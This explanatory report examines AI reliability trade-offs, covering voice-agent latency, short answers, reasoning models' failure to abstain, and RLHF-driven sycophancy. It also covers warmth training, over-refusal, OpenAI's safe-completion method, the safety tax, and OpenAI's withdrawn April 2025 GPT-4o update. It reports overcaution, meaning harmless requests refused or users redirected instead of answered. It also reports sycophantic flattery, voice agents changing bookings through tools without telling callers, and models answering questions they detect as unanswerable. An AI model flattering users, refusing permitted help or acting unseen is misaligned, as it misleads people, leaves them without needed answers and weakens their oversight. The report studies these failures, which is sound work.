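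The gap between GPT-realtime and GPT-5 probably overstates how much speech reduces accuracy. GPT-4o, an older text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, got only 16.5% of the questions right, about 5 points above GPT-realtime and 37 points below GPT-5 at high effort. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the reasoning and the stronger model, not from the voice. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with simulated customers who asked for refunds, flight changes and help with phone plans. GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of the tasks by text. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% when the audio was clean, nearly as many as text models that don't reason, and 26% to 38% when there were background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

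Audio Flamingo 3, a weak open voice model, did not become more accurate when given more time. Its thinking mode increased response time from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, and accuracy went from 1.7% to 1.5%. Lin and colleagues also built a system in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model put it into speech. The system solved 59.1% of the maths problems, but users would have waited 10.5 seconds to hear anything, and the speech sometimes contradicted GPT-5's reasoning.

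Newer voice models need much less time to reason well. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists several of them at more than one reasoning setting. The scores below are from late 2026 and cover Big Bench Audio, a test of spoken reasoning problems, and a newer version of τ-Voice.

| Model and setting | Spoken reasoning: right | Spoken reasoning: not right | τ-Voice tasks completed | Seconds to first audio |
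|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 71.3% | 28.7% | 26.2% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 96.6% | 3.4% | 37.7% | 2.99 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, minimal | 86.8% | 13.2% | 38.0% | 0.97 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high | 95.8% | 4.2% | 45.7% | 1.21 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini, minimal | 62.7% | 37.3% | 22.5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini, high | 74.7% | 25.3% | 29.4% | 4.28 |

Gemini made nearly 90% fewer errors on spoken reasoning when it took two more seconds to answer, a gain of about 12 points of accuracy per extra second. Mini gained about 3.5 points per extra second. GPT-Realtime-2.1 at its minimal setting was both faster and more accurate than Mini at its high setting, so a developer who picks the smaller model for speed and then turns up its reasoning may get slower and less accurate answers than the larger model gives at minimal.

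Some models in the same table are fast and accurate. Phonic 1.1 gets 99.5% of the spoken reasoning problems right and starts speaking after 0.8 seconds. It also completes 82.8% of the τ-Voice tasks, compared with 38.8% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, which OpenAI released in February 2026. The spoken reasoning test is fairly easy, though. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime from August 2025 gets 83.3% on it, so a high score doesn't mean a model could solve competition maths aloud.

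A short time to first audio also doesn't mean the answer came quickly. GPT-Realtime-2 can open with a phrase like "let me check that" while it reasons. OpenAI took this further with GPT-Live, in which one model keeps the conversation going while a larger one searches or reasons in the background. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes a similar method, which kept silences very short for most test questions even when the reasoning took much longer. These designs shorten the silences that bother users without reducing the time spent on the answer. GPT-Live did better on science and web research in OpenAI's own tests, but as *One model talks, another one thinks* points out, those tests compare it only with OpenAI's previous voice mode.

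People sometimes prefer a less accurate setting. The standard version of Gemini 3.8 Live completes 30.1% of the τ-Voice tasks, while its Extended Thinking version completes 68.6%. But Artificial Analysis also runs an arena that ranks voice agents by preference, and there the standard version scores 1,083 and Extended Thinking scores 960. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the standard version would win about two in three comparisons between them.

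Some errors in voice products come from processing audio rather than from replying quickly. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) reports a test of six current models on 354 conversations in ten languages, with the user's side supplied either as a transcript or as audio. Meta's Muse Spark met all the requirements in 64.0% of conversations with transcripts and 32.4% with audio. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Omni scored 60.9% with transcripts and 60.2% with audio. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, so the ranking needs independent confirmation, but the test shows that a model's score can fall by about half just because the input is audio instead of text. Muse Spark's score recovered more when the researchers replaced the earlier turns with the model's own transcripts than when they replaced only the latest question.

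*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, between live voice models and models from the same families that process a finished recording. The live models were about 10 percentage points less accurate at recognising cues in a speaker's voice. The difference was statistically significant in three of seven pairs, and the largest difference was 21 points, between Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models in a pair may differ in more than speed, so these figures are a rough upper estimate of the accuracy lost by running live.

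Fast voice agents can also fail by staying silent. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) found that Gemini Live 3.1 completed tasks fastest, in 4.25 seconds, but produced no speech in 22% of cases. In most of those cases it still used its tools, so a caller might hear nothing while the agent changed a booking. A slower system, which chained separate models for transcription, reasoning and speech, always replied but took 10.12 seconds. It was also the worst at handling callers who corrected themselves mid-sentence, scoring 0.176 to GPT-Realtime's 0.588.

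### Short answers

The best-known evidence that brevity causes errors comes from Phare, a benchmark by the Paris testing company Giskard. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* compares models under a neutral instruction and an instruction to be concise. Most models became less reliable when told to be brief. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes Giskard's researchers as putting the worst drop in "hallucination resistance" at 20%. The Decoder reported large drops for Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, and largely stable results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both outlets were relaying Giskard's results, not replicating them.

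Giskard's explanation is that correcting a false belief often takes more words than accepting it. Suppose a user asks for a one-line answer on why a town's new phone mast made people ill. "Radiation from the mast" fits on one line. A good answer would have to explain that people did report headaches but the mast wasn't switched on at the time, and say what else might have caused them. But many corrections are short. If someone asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, "He won only one" is an adequate reply. The stable results for the two Claude models also suggest that developers can train a model to correct a false premise briefly.

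Brevity probably does more harm to models without hidden reasoning. If such a model replies with only the total of a restaurant bill, it has no room to work through the items. A model that reasons first can add them up out of sight and still reply with one number. The models in Phare's comparison are from 2024 and early 2025, and most answered without a long reasoning stage, so the 20% figure may overstate the problem for current products.

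Longer answers have their own risk, because each added claim could be false. Google's AI summaries average more than one unsupported claim each. At the rate Xu and colleagues found, a summary with three claims would average about 0.3 unsupported claims. Asking for a short answer is therefore reasonable when the question is sound and the user wants one fact, but riskier when the question might rest on a mistake.

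### Longer reasoning and questions with no answer

A dog's owner asks a chatbot how much prednisone to give the dog. The prescription is for 5 mg per kilogram, but the owner doesn't mention the dog's weight. Reasoning can't supply the weight, so a reliable model would ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a key detail, some rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer. The test measures how often a model declines to answer, expresses doubt or points out the problem.

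Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average in such cases. They did worse even on maths and science, the subjects such training targets. For some of these tests, the researchers took ordinary word problems and deleted everything before the final question. Given only "How many loaves did she have left?", a reasoning model might make up a number of loaves and continue solving the problem.

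They also varied s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy on answerable problems rose as the limit increased, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

*AbstentionBench* found that reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that these models can internally detect that a problem has no solution and still answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too heavily, which matches the argument about scoring rules that favour guessing. Some of the doubt may be a habit of style, though, because s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. A standing instruction that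 described when not to answer improved abstention in both kinds of model without making them much too cautious, so developers can fix part of the problem easily.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) connects this work with three other results. Yin and colleagues found that training a model to reason made it more likely to call on tools it didn't have, even when the training covered only school maths. Suleymanov and colleagues found that reasoning made a small model leak sensitive information more often without a safeguard (84% versus 74%), but less often when a second step flagged and rewrote risky passages (42% versus 47%). Bastounis and colleagues proved that a system that always answers, and answers consistently when a question is reworded, must hallucinate infinitely often on some kinds of problem unless it can in effect work out when to say "I don't know".

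Ravikumar argues that all three results show a need for calibrated abstention. The leak experiment supports a narrower point: the same reasoning can help or harm depending on what the system does with it. Its figures come from single runs. Ravikumar acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to current language models, and his paper contains no new experiments. He accepts that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in released products. His evidence that a gap remains includes the same 24% figure, which comes from two pairs of models that are now well over a year old.

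OpenAI's small reasoning models vary widely in how often they decline to answer. In the SimpleQA results that Ravikumar reprints, o1-mini declined 28.5% of the questions in 2024 and got 63.4% wrong. GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason before answering, declined 0.9% and got 90.5% wrong, so the two models had almost the same accuracy. In 2025, o4-mini declined almost none of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half. All of these models except GPT-4o mini reason first, so OpenAI's other training choices probably explain most of the variation.

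Current reasoning models can also be good at declining to answer. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon, at its high reasoning setting, with the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the latest version of AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.5 was far more likely to guess at its highest setting, so the result depends on the developer. But every question on that test has an answer, and a model that declines when it can't recall a date may still calculate a dose for a dog of unknown weight. The 24% drop on unanswerable questions may therefore persist in some newer models, and these factual scores can't show whether it does. Many current models have adjustable reasoning, so a developer could check by asking about the dog at each setting.

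## Do warmth and fewer refusals make an assistant less reliable?

Developers can make an assistant seem more helpful by giving it a warmer manner or by making it refuse fewer requests. Warmth has raised error rates in several experiments, though the size of the increase depends heavily on the training method. Refusing less doesn't have to make a product less safe, and OpenAI found a training method that improved both safety and helpfulness in its own tests.

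### How training on preferences rewards agreement

During post-training, developers often show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then train the assistant to write responses that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters tend to favour responses that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement more highly, and the assistant learns to agree.

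Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far this can go. In their analysis, training changes the probability of each response in proportion to its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × reward)

Here *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the assistant initially agrees with it 20% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing response to a correction 60% of the time. In the usual kind of reward model, the agreeing response then gets a higher reward, by the logarithm of the raters' odds of choosing it, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the assistant's odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power *β*. The assistant agrees 27% of the time at *β* = 1, 46% at *β* = 3 and 65% at *β* = 5, so a mild preference among raters can give the product a strong tendency to agree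 with false beliefs.

The effect is much smaller when the model rarely agreed to begin with. An assistant that initially agrees 1% of the time reaches only 7% at *β* = 5. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the model's answers already varied, and these are often the questions where a user most needs an independent answer.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections for each question, and the agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring response from larger and larger batches, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. It increased sycophancy overall in this test, where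 a model with full RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before it.

Users' ratings may be more biased than those of independent workers, because users judge answers to their own questions and may share the misconceptions in those questions. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, but OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The tendency to agree with users is also widespread. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, cites a study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human responses did.

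*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve this, because a choice between two responses can't fully separate "better" from "more agreeable". Even if that is true, developers can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, a penalty subtracted whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20%. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the researchers didn't train a model with their correction.

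Anthropic has reported progress with a different method, adding training data about personal guidance. It then measured half as much sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship advice, and saw improvements in other areas too. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that developers can remove a good deal of sycophancy without giving up preference training.

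### Training models to sound warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) tested whether a warmer style by itself makes a model less accurate. It covers five models from 2024: two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral Small, Alibaba's Qwen 32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies. To check that this worked, they used a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new versions warmer.

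Both versions of each model then answered 500 questions from each of three tests (general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine) and 125 from a test of disinformation. The original versions got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the model and test. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge.

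The gap also depended on what else the user wrote. The researchers extended the questions with sentences that expressed a feeling, an attitude towards the model or a wrong guess at the answer.

| What the message contained | Extra errors from the warm version, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
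| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the increase in errors was about 60% larger when users expressed sadness than when they asked the question alone, which is worrying because people often turn to a friendly chatbot when they are upset. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each of the four tests was below 10 points.

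The researchers left refusals out of three of the four tests, so these are mostly error rates among answers and don't show whether the warm versions also answered more questions. A summary of the paper by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, gives an example of the errors. Most models will say that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response" and explain its supposed benefits.

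Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm versions wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points. All the warm versions except the smallest Llama did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths. The warm versions also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

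The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the condition, the cold versions had error rates from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm versions. If retraining alone had made the models less reliable, the cold versions should have become less reliable too.

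### Is warmth really the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, blame the training data instead. They trained three small models on different versions of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version, which Ibrahim and colleagues hadn't tried, kept the original replies. Another was warm throughout, and a third varied its tone with the task. The table averages the changes in accuracy for the three models.

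| Test | Original tone | Warm | Tone varied by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| General knowledge | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medicine | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

All three versions lost accuracy, and the warm one did no worse overall than the one with the original tone. So most of the loss in these models came from training on conversations very different from the test questions.

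This doesn't overturn the *Nature* result, because the two experiments differ. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their models had only about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models in the cold comparison had at least 32 billion, where their sizes are public, and small models seem easier to damage. The original replies also came from older versions of ChatGPT, so imitating them might have made a newer model worse, whereas the cold replies were GPT-4o rewrites. Neither team tried both a cold version and an unchanged version on the same models, which would help settle the question.

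Warmth also did some harm when Shi and colleagues used more suitable data. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, with replies either always warm or varied in tone. The always-warm versions lost an average of one point or less on the three tests in the table. But they lost 15 points on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, while the varied-tone versions gained 2. MASK has only 125 questions and the results varied widely between models, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, training a model to be warm in every reply may make it less likely to give a correct answer that it is able to give.

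A developer can also ask for warmth in the standing instructions, without retraining the model. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this caused smaller and less consistent losses than retraining did. Shi and colleagues found that a general instruction to be warm cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss and scored highest of the eight instructions they tried.

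The trade-off between warmth and accuracy therefore looks like a product of particular training methods and instructions. "I'm sorry you've had such a bad week, but the capital of France is Paris" is both warm and correct. A small part of the trade-off may be harder to avoid, because some users will find any correction a little cold. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier by adding phrases like "Good question", and it says it avoided the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the company's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. But this change was much smaller than the one in the *Nature* experiment, and a test for flattery wouldn't necessarily catch factual errors.

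### When caution leaves people without an answer

An assistant can also fail upset users by being too cautious. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering.

Such a reply doesn't add to a count of false answers and may look safe to a developer, but it may leave the user worse off. Suppose a man finds his confused mother beside a half-empty packet of painkillers and asks how many tablets would be dangerous. Someone planning self-harm might ask a similar question, but this man needs to know how urgent the situation is and whom to call. A woman who suspects her former partner of tracking her car might ask where people hide tracking devices. If the assistant refuses because a stalker could ask the same thing, she may not find the device.

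OR-Bench measures over-refusal in much the same way as XSTest. Besides overreacting to alarming words, models also overreact to harmless requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, according to research cited in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) counts partial refusals separately from full ones and also tests longer conversations. In one, a model helped with a language lesson and then refused a harmless request later in the same lesson.

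A low refusal rate on harmless prompts means little unless the model still refuses harmful ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measured both refusal rates in small reasoning models after several kinds of safety training. Training on a dataset called SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection against harmful ones. A method called R2D blocked many more harmful requests, but often blocked many more harmless ones too. The paper's own method balanced the two better on all the models tested, though it still refused some harmless requests. Since different training gave better results on the same models, at least part of the over-refusal with R2D was avoidable.

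The mix of requests also affects how to interpret these scores. Suppose an assistant refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, three-quarters of its refusals are correct. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, about 97% of its refusals are wrong. Real harmless requests rarely sound as alarming as the ones in these tests, so the true share should be lower, but a product with many ordinary users can still make far more mistaken refusals than its test score suggests.

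### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how easily this can go wrong. They asked the company's o3 model twice for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance, wording the request differently each time. It gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious, though the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

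The researchers, who all worked at OpenAI, replaced this training with a method they call safe-completion. It teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a score for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

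reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. A full set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the overview. One weakness of multiplying the scores is that a complete answer with a minor safety violation, scoring 1 and 0.7, would earn 0.7, more than the fully safe overview.

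GPT-5 withheld the figures when it got the engineering version of the fireworks question. It pointed the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, it scored slightly higher than the other version on harmless and ambiguous requests and more than one point higher on malicious ones.

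Some of the large gain on malicious requests may come from more informative refusals, because a bare refusal scores 1 and general safety information scores 2. The researchers scored helpfulness only for responses that the grader considered safe. On malicious requests about illegal activities, the safe-completion version did slightly worse on safety, though its unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

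Human reviewers gave similar results on 2,000 prompts about illegal activities. They didn't see OpenAI's policy, so they couldn't favor a model simply for matching it.

| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe-completion | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

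The controlled pair is the better evidence, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. It shows that OpenAI could make the model more helpful than refusal training did without making it less safe overall. "Safe" here means unlikely to help someone do harm. The tests were OpenAI's own, and they don't show whether the extra information was true.

Some of the trade-off in refusals is unavoidable. A licensed fireworks technician and someone planning an attack can send identical messages and need the same figures, so a model that sees only the message has to give the figures to both or to neither. Safe-completion helps the technician with everything else, but the developer could treat the two differently only with more information about the user, such as proof of a licence.

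Other researchers have kept the refusals and tried to make them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activity as it answers, so that it still refuses harmful requests but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. This is a smaller change than safe-completion because it doesn't change which requests the model refuses.

### Does safety training make models worse at reasoning?

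Training a model to refuse harmful requests can reduce its accuracy on unrelated problems. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The refusals included either very short reasoning or the longer reasoning in SafeChain. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three maths and science tests and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

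| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding SafeChain refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and much more likely to give harmful answers. The short refusals nearly eliminated the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary Qwen model. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards.

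Their own results give reason to doubt that the tax is unavoidable. When they used SafeChain on another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, accuracy on the science test fell by 8 points and harmful answers rose by 1 point, so that model's training can't have been the best available. DeepSeek's model lost only 1 point on the same test with SafeChain, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data. Training on text that resembles a model's own output may disturb its other abilities less, which would also fit Shi and colleagues' finding that unsuitable conversations caused most of the damage in their experiment.

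Later methods reduced the loss further. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The resulting models were about as safe as ones with full safety training, and their reasoning in maths, science and programming stayed close to the original level. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also recommends LoRA for ordinary models that don't reason at length.

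Reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its own attempts instead of copying examples, also seems to help. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared several kinds of safety training on Qwen3-8B. The version with reinforcement learning scored best on two safety tests and three maths tests, including 96.4% on MATH500. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts a safety tax only when a model reasons worse after safety training than it did before. By that definition, safety training doesn't automatically cause a tax, and researchers have to measure it for each method.

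Some researchers still expect a small loss in performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that safety training "will inevitably" reduce general performance and that existing remedies leave a slight loss. That fairly describes many methods, but even if every method tried so far caused a loss, a better one might still exist. The large losses that Huang and colleagues reported clearly depended on their training data and method, since other approaches made models safer with much less damage.

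But LoRA doesn't prevent every side effect of retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to make four of their five models warmer, and those models still became less accurate. Keeping most of a model's parameters fixed may preserve its ability to solve maths problems, but training the small added part can still make it agree with a user who is wrong.

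## How do developers weigh responsiveness against reliability?

A better training method helps users only if the developer releases the resulting model. Developers base that decision largely on tests, which quickly show whether people like a new version but can miss an increase in flattery or false answers. OpenAI has explained in unusual detail how this happened with a ChatGPT update that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

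### How a new version reaches users

Developers often change the model inside a product without changing its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single candidate and ran a series of checks on it.

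Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and general chat. They allow exact comparisons between an old version and a new one, but they only detect problems that someone thought to test for.

Expert testers also talk to the candidate model, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks". A tester who spends an afternoon with a model may notice a new habit of praising bad ideas even if nobody has written a test for it. But a small group is unlikely to come across a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations, and the testers' impressions are hard to weigh against scores.

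In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests, which had written criteria that a candidate model must meet before launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It tested for hallucination and deception too, but used those tests "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". A candidate model that stated more falsehoods than its predecessor could therefore still have passed.

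In an A/B test, the developer gives a candidate model to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures capture an error only if it changes what users do, and they can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a candidate gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, and the test covers 20,000 conversations. We'd expect two dangerous answers, but there is a 14% chance of none. If only one in five users reports such an answer, there is a 67% chance that the developer receives no reports. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, they would receive about 50,000 dangerous answers a week.

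A staged rollout gives the new version to more users in steps, so that monitoring can catch some of these faults before they reach everyone. If it does, the developer can roll back to the old version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in June 2025 the company withdrew an update to o4-mini after less than a week. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. That kind of monitoring works when a fault sets off a filter, which a plausible but wrong birthday wouldn't do. A rollback also can't undo anything people have already done on the model's advice.

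### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its release note, the company promised better problem-solving, better choices about which memories to save, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

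OpenAI's update combined several changes, some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The training reward is a weighted mix of signals, so adding one can reduce the influence of the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this effect was broad.

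OpenAI had found each change beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how such changes can still cause problems together. Suppose an honest reply scores 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 9. The honest reply gets the higher weighted total as long as the main signal has more than 40% of the weight. If that weight starts at 70% and each of three changes lowers it by 12 points, any one change leaves it at 58% and the honest reply still wins, but all three leave it at 34% and the model learns to flatter. A developer who tested the changes one at a time wouldn't see the problem.

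OpenAI did test the combined version. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company also hadn't explicitly asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

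The company then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first explained that week that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May is more useful because in it OpenAI admits giving the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts.

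Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered releasing the update despite testers' unease the biggest mistake. He was probably right about this update, but one bad release can't show how much weight testers' impressions should get in general. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happened often, giving testers a veto would have blocked good updates too. A test for flattery would have helped more, because it could have shown whether the testers' vague doubts were justified.

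OpenAI had also trusted user preference earlier, when it updated GPT-4o in August 2024. It said that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it couldn't yet describe exactly how the responses differed. A company in that position can't tell whether users prefer the new answers because they are more accurate or because they are more flattering.

### Which promised changes OpenAI made

OpenAI promised a long list of changes in its two accounts. Its later publications show whether it carried out most of the main ones.

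| Promise | Public evidence by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI reported internal tests for flattery when it made GPT-5 friendlier in August 2025 |
| Measure how well models follow its rules | It published a set of tests for this in March 2026 |
| Give users more control over personality | ChatGPT has settings for style, tone, warmth and emoji |
| Announce subtle changes and explain known limitations | It announces many changes of tone, usually without listing limitations |
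| Add an optional "alpha" test phase for some releases | The release notes don't mention one |
| Let behaviour problems block a release | There is little public evidence either way |

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented the tests in the second row almost 11 months after the promise. The tests measure how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave.

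OpenAI has become more open about small changes, but not consistently. In March 2026 it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers like "You'll never believe…", a detail it might once have left out. But on 10 January that year, when it shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings, it accidentally shortened it at a third, Extended, which people choose when they want more reasoning. Extended gave them less reasoning than before until 4 February, which is also the date of the surviving entry in OpenAI's release notes.

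The last promise matters most for reliability. OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because companies rarely announce the updates they hold back.

### Google and Apple withdraw some answers

Google launched AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, users shared summaries that suggested putting glue on pizza to hold the cheese in place and eating at least one small rock a day. The first idea came from an old joke on the forum Reddit, and the second from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

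Liz Reid, then Google's head of search, wrote in a company blog post that Google had tested its AI search summaries extensively, but that millions of people had then used them for many searches it hadn't seen before. She also said that some of the circulating screenshots were fake. Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including improving its detection of nonsensical questions, limiting satire and user-written content as sources, and no longer showing summaries for some searches where they hadn't been helpful.

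Reid added that summaries had broken Google's content policies in fewer than one in seven million unique searches. That figure suggests harmful or obscene content was rare, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a summary can be wrong without breaking a policy.

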